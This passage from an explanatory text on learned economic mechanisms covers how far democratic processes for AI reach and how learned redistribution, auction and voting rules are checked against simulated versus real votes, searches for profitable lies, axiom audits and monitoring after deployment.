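| 4 | Produces binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use democratic processes |

In 2023 Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and evaluate principles for a language model. The company removed duplicates, edited the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this process at about level 1. The process could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had committed in advance to rules for accepting or rejecting the principles. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) adds that the process gave no formal guarantees, so a large group could not be sure that its principles would be kept. It also says that, in practice, a company's board may often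 decide on the principles instead.

A process can rank at a high level without being representative. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts, which puts it at level 4, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The company's Community Forums are meant to be representative, but they only inform its decisions. Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately from its power, and warn that giving a poor process more power can commit an organisation to a bad decision. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) argue that a decision has only a weak claim to legitimacy when its participants select themselves. They prefer panels chosen at random to match the population, with access to experts. By that standard, the food project's volunteers were a weak basis for binding decisions, and leaving the final choice to a dispatcher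 was sensible.

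## How a learned mechanism can be checked against what people wanted

A mechanism trained on data from the right people can still differ from what they wanted. The participant model may have mispredicted their behavior, the network may have learned a quirk of its training data, or the people may have changed since. Different tests detect different failures, and some tests are weaker than they seem.

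### Predicted votes and real ones

The most direct test is to let new people live under the rule and then vote on it. This is slow and expensive, so a designer may rely on simulated players instead. The redistribution study shows the risk of doing so, since Koster and colleagues reported both the votes predicted using simulated players and the votes people cast. The table gives the learned rule's share of the vote against two of the baselines. The richer player always had 10 coins.

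| Coins of each poorer player | Libertarian, predicted | Libertarian, cast | Liberal egalitarian, predicted | Liberal egalitarian, cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.6% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 66.6% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 52.3% | 57.5% | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10 | 52.1% | 59.9% | 51.9% | 64.5% |

With the strict egalitarian baseline included, the simulated players correctly predicted the winner in 14 of 15 contests. Their predicted vote shares were off by about 5 percentage points on average. They also correctly ranked the three baselines by how hard they were to beat.

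The exception was the contest with the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal groups, where the simulation predicted a narrow win but the learned rule got only 43.5% of the votes. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the predicted vote share hardly changed with the endowments, while the real share ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. A designer who had seen only the simulation would have thought the learned rule slightly better for every group, and would have used it even in the groups where most votes went against it.

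Chance could explain some of these gaps. When all four players have 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, so the last row shows the same contest twice. The learned rule got 59.9% of the votes in one and 64.5% in the other. But across both, it got 63.3% of 504 votes, 11 points above the prediction. Even if the four members of each group had always voted alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a hundred trials.

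The reason may be that the voting formula counted only a player's own payouts, while real voters seem to have had other motives too. A shortage of data is probably not the reason, since 966 of the 4,809 training games had equal endowments.

Simulated players did better in the common-resource game, where they had to predict how people would play but not how they would vote. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* reports that the predicted earnings, inequality and number of active players closely matched the human results, even for the simple rule, which was absent from the training data. The researchers suggest that such a model could in theory evaluate any new mechanism for the game. That is plausible for earnings, but the simulated players had no opinions about the mechanism, so they could not predict that people would rate the simple rule above the planner,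 which surprised the researchers.

Trials with people can also be too short to reveal harms that develop slowly. In simulation, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the first planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under the equal rule. The human games stopped after 40 rounds, so they could not test most of that prediction.

### Reading the rule

If people can read a rule, they can object to it before it takes effect. The redistribution network was simple enough to read. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, there are 11 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 1,375, possible combinations of contributions. Because the network has no memory, a program can compute the payouts for each one, including those that no group ever played. The researchers could not do this for the human referees because they knew the referees' decisions only for rounds that were played.

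The researchers' map of the rule is less complete than such a list because it averages over the three poorer players. They give three quarters of their coins on average if each gives 3 of 4, but also if two give everything and the third gives a single coin. Both cases fall on the same point of the map, although a rule that withholds money from low contributors would treat the third player very differently in the two cases. Checking how the rule treats a single poor free rider requires looking at the payouts themselves.

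A complete check is impossible when the network has a memory. If the payouts in round ten can depend on everything the players did in all ten rounds, there are more than 10³¹ histories to look up instead of 1,375 combinations. Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have analysed their rule as they did if the network had had a memory. Researchers can still test such a network by changing one input, as they did when they gave the common-resource planner false readings of the pool, but this reveals only the effects they think to test.

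A designer can also replace the network with a simple rule that people can learn and argue about, as the common-resource researchers did with their formula. The formula needs its own trial, however, and good results for it are not evidence that the network is acceptable. Two rules can produce the same total earnings but exclude different people, so similar totals do not make the formula and the network interchangeable. An and Du mention a method that fits decision trees to voting rules to show which features of the ballots decide the winner, but they list reliably extracting readable rules from networks as an open problem.

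### Searching for profitable lies

If people can gain by misreporting, their reports are poor evidence of what they want. Regret measures this temptation. It is the most a person could gain by lying, given what everyone else reports:

$$\text{regret}_i=\max_{b}\ u_i(b,\,v_{-i})-u_i(v_i,\,v_{-i})$$

Here *v*ᵢ is person *i*'s true valuation, *b* is any report they might make instead, *v*₋ᵢ stands for the other people's reports, and *u* is person *i*'s resulting gain, measured by their true valuation.

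Suppose an item in a first-price auction is worth 10 to Ana, and Ben has bid 4. If Ana honestly bids 10, she wins, pays 10 and gains nothing. A bid just above 4 would also win and would gain her nearly 6, so her regret is nearly 6. But a search that tries only bids of 8 and above will pick 8 as her best bid and estimate her regret at 2, making the auction look much less vulnerable to dishonest bidding than it is.

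*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting et al., 2017) introduced RegretNet, a pair of auction networks. During training, the program searches for each bidder's most profitable lie for each set of sampled valuations. It then adjusts both networks to raise revenue and reduce regret, the amount bidders could gain by lying, and penalises regret more heavily for as long as it persists.

The search usually starts from random false bids and moves each one in small steps, in whichever direction raises the bidder's gain. This can fail in Ana's auction. From a bid of 8, the search moves down because slightly lower bids are better. With 300 steps of 0.001, it stops at 7.7 and gives a regret estimate of 2.3. A single step of 5 takes it to 3, where Ana loses the auction. Every bid near 3 also loses, so no small change raises her gain and the search stays there.

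Checking every possible lie avoids this problem but quickly becomes impossible. A bidder who can choose among 1,000 bids for each of ten items has 10³⁰ possible reports.

*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used better methods to repeat the searches on several trained auctions. Two of these, ALGnet and RegretFormer, were successors to RegretNet. ALGnet is trained against a second network that searches for lies, and RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), uses a more elaborate network. The table covers auctions of ten items to three bidders, with each item worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

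| Auction | Starting bids in the original search | Steps from each | Regret originally found | Regret found by You and colleagues | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 300 | 300 | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretNet's original figure held up, ALGnet's tripled, and RegretFormer's rose about seventyfold. RegretFormer also appeared to earn the most revenue, but that revenue was calculated assuming honest bids. Bidders could gain so much by lying that they would not bid honestly, so at least some of the extra revenue probably doesn't exist. The same mistake occurred with the imaginary algorithm in Ana and Ben's first auction.

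The better method starts with lies about one item at a time. With 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items, this takes only 10,000 tries per bidder. A bidder can always lie about just one item, so the true regret is at least the gain from the best such lie. For ALGnet, this minimum was 0.0022, higher than the 0.0016 found by the original search, so that figure was too low. You et al. then used the best single-item lies, separately and combined, as starting points for the usual search. In an auction with five bidders, this took 1.2 hours and found as much regret as a conventional search that took 217 hours.

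Even the new figures are minimums, because a search can miss profitable lies. For RegretFormer, You and colleagues had to add 240 starting points, most of them near honest bids or lies they had already found, so the true regret may be higher still. The figures are also averages, so a regret of 0.001 could mean that every bidder can gain 0.001 by lying, or that one bidder in a thousand can gain 1, the full value of an item.

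The same kind of search can test mechanisms that respond to actions instead of reports. In the tax simulation, the workers who learned to alternate between high and low incomes in effect found a profitable way to game the schedule.

### Guarantees in place of searches

A designer can avoid searching for profitable lies by choosing a family of rules in which no bidder can gain by lying. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) describes how to train such a family. For each possible outcome, the auction multiplies each bidder's reported value by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds a learned bonus for that outcome. It picks the outcome with the highest total. Each bidder pays according to how much their presence lowered the part of the total that excludes their own value, as in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism.

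Suppose all the weights are 1 and there is a bonus of 6 for leaving the item unsold. If Ana bids 10 and Ben bids 4, Ana wins. Without her, the best total would have been the bonus of 6, so she pays 6. Any other bid above 6 would have won at the same price, and a bid below 6 would have lost her an item worth 10 to her. Training can change the bonus, but no setting gives Ana or Ben a reason to lie about what the item is worth to them.

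The most profitable auction may lie outside the family that has this guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the designer's assumptions about bidders. If Ana wants to keep the item away from Ben, and the auction can't account for this, she may still gain by misreporting.

Certification means training a flexible network first and proving something about it afterwards. In 2020 Curry and colleagues published a way to calculate a trained auction's regret exactly. As *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* points out, this measures the regret but does not remove it. According to An and Du, certification so far works only in restricted settings, and a certificate may not hold for valuations outside the range the designer checked.

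Neither a certificate nor a built-in guarantee shows that people want the outcome. For example, a rule that always gives the item to Ben, whatever people report, has zero regret.

### The right winners for the wrong reasons

Voting theorists judge rules by axioms, which are precise statements of principle. For example, anonymity requires that the result not depend on who cast which ballot, and neutrality requires that a rule not favor an option because of its name. If A and B swap names on every ballot, they must also swap in the result. An audit checks whether a learned rule obeys such axioms.

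Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, found that a network can reproduce most of a fair rule's results without being fair itself. They trained networks to copy the winners that standard voting rules pick in artificial elections with up to 77 voters and seven options. One network copied plurality, under which the option with the most first places wins. Plurality always satisfies neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all options alike. The network got the winners wrong in only 4.6% of elections but violated neutrality in 19.5%. The test elections came from the same distribution as the training data, so distribution shift cannot explain the violations.

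The contrast is less stark than it looks because the neutrality test is much harder. For each election, the researchers tried 50 random ways of renaming the options and counted a failure if any of them changed the result. A network that made errors at random 4.6% of the time would fail this test in about nine elections out of ten. The real network failed in about a fifth of them, so its errors must have been concentrated in particular elections. Hornischer and Terzopoulou note that one can find the results surprisingly bad or surprisingly good. Either way, in the elections that failed the test, an option could win or lose because of its place in a list, which no candidate would accept as a reason.

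More training examples did not solve the problem. The researchers added copies of the training elections with the options renamed, which ought to teach a network that names don't matter. These copies were an easily made substitute for new elections for predicting winners, but they did not reliably improve neutrality more than the same number of new elections did.

The researchers then trained networks on the axioms themselves instead of training them to copy existing rules. The table shows how often some of these networks and two known rules satisfied four axioms in elections with up to 55 voters and five options. The Condorcet principle requires that an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote be the only winner. Independence requires, roughly, that a losing option not become a winner if nobody changes how they rank it against the option that beat it.

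| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 37.2% |
| Stable Voting, a recent rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 43.0% |
| Standard network | 77.8% | 75.8% | 92.5% | 39.5% |
| Network that averages the ballots | 100% | 72.5% | 94.2% | 41.8% |
| The same, also averaged over all renamings | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 41.2% |

The last network does slightly better than the Borda count and almost as well as Stable Voting, and it picks different winners from every known rule in the comparison about 9% of the time or more. Its perfect scores come from how it was built and run rather than from training. It satisfies anonymity because it averages the ballots before doing anything else, and neutrality because the researchers ran it on every possible renaming of the options and averaged the results. The standard network was trained with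 a penalty for violating anonymity but still violated it in more than a fifth of elections. Building principles of equal treatment into the design therefore works much better than rewarding the network for following them. Koster and colleagues also built equal treatment of seats into their redistribution network.

No rule in the table comes close to satisfying independence every time, and Arrow's theorem implies that none can without giving up something else. An audit is therefore often more useful if it measures how often a rule breaks an axiom, not just whether it ever could. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) measures this for rules that elect committees. Networks trained to avoid violations had fewer of them than many well-known rules. The rates depended heavily on how the voters' preferences were distributed, so a designer should run the audit on preferences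 like those of the people who will use the rule.

A rule that rarely violates an axiom can still be unjust if the violations always harm the same group. Under one of the axioms that Caiata and colleagues used, if 100 voters are electing five people, any candidate whom at least 20 voters rank first should get a seat. A rule might break this axiom in only 1% of elections but deny the same minority its seat every time.

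Sampling also limits what an audit can prove. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested each axiom on 400 elections. A rule that passed all 400 could still fail in up to about 0.7% of elections. Seven options can be renamed in 5,040 ways, so testing 50 random renamings of an election can also miss a failure.

The standard axioms also don't always match what people want. The food charity's program would fail an anonymity test because the participants deliberately gave staff more influence. An auditor has to know which principles the people concerned accept before counting a violation as a fault.

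### After the rule is in use

All of these tests show how a rule works for a group of people at one time. In the experiments by Balaguer and colleagues, people's behaviour changed as the rule changed during training, and behaviour can keep changing after training as people learn which choices benefit them.

If the participant model predicts this month's behaviour much less accurately than it did at launch, people are acting differently and the results of the original trial may no longer apply. This check catches only changes in behaviour. Someone who has come to think a tax unfair may go on paying it, so a designer also needs to ask people again from time to time, as in the repeated kidney surveys. In the food charity, another signal that is easy to collect would be how often dispatchers reject the program's first choice, although this would mainly reveal the staff's dissatisfaction.

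Finding out whether another rule would now be better is harder, because once a rule applies to everyone, nobody can see what would have happened without it. A designer could keep a few randomly chosen groups under the old rule for comparison. That would be easier to justify for food deliveries than for taxes or kidney allocation.

Bidders can also learn to exploit a rule that keeps learning. An and Du describe research on this problem in repeated auctions, where the seller adjusts the auction based on past bids. Suppose Ana bids in two monthly second-price auctions for items worth 10 to her, and Ben bids 4 both times. In the second month, the seller sets a minimum price of 90% of Ana's first bid.

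| Ana's first bid | Gain in the first month | Minimum price in the second month | Gain in the second month | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 6 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 11.5 |

Each auction has zero regret on its own, so a search for profitable lies within a single month would find none, but Ana gains 4.5 over the two months by lying. Strategic raters could similarly influence a language model's next version. The test therefore has to cover the procedure for updating the rule as well as the rule. The alternative is to freeze the rule between reviews and treat every update as a new mechanism that needs a new trial. People who know their behaviour will shape the next version would still have an incentive to lie, but somebody would have a chance to notice the manipulation before that version takes effect.

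### What the data cannot supply

Tests on new data usually share the assumptions of the training data. The redistribution network was trained to win votes, and its trial used the same measure of success. If people voted mostly for whatever paid them more, they did so in both the training data and the trial. The trial could show that the network had learned to win votes from new people, but not that votes were the right thing to aim for. Similarly, a model of people's priorities for allocating kidneys could predict every answer in a new survey and still misrepresent respondents who wanted a lottery, if neither that survey nor the original one offered that option.

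To catch an error of this kind, a designer needs a statement of the mechanism's purpose that does not come from its training data. For the investment game, the statement might include the requirement "Nobody who contributes everything should end the round with fewer coins than they started with." A program could check this against all 1,375 combinations of contributions. The liberal egalitarian rule would fail, because a player who contributes all 10 of their coins when each of the others contributes all 4 of theirs gets back only 8.8. People could then decide openly whether to accept this result or whether the requirement was too strict.

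Writing such a statement again raises the question of whose values count, because others may disagree with whoever writes it. An and Du say it is an open problem who should choose the principles for a learned rule and how others could contest the choice. A statement can also contain requirements that no rule can satisfy together, as Arrow's theorem shows, though it is better to discover this before training than after. And if people revise the statement whenever the rule violates it, it will soon just describe what the rule does.

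The common-resource planner sometimes cut off players who had just returned a sizeable amount. This would have counted as a failure if the researchers had written beforehand that nobody who returns a fair share should be shut out. They had written no such statement, and total earnings alone showed no problem.
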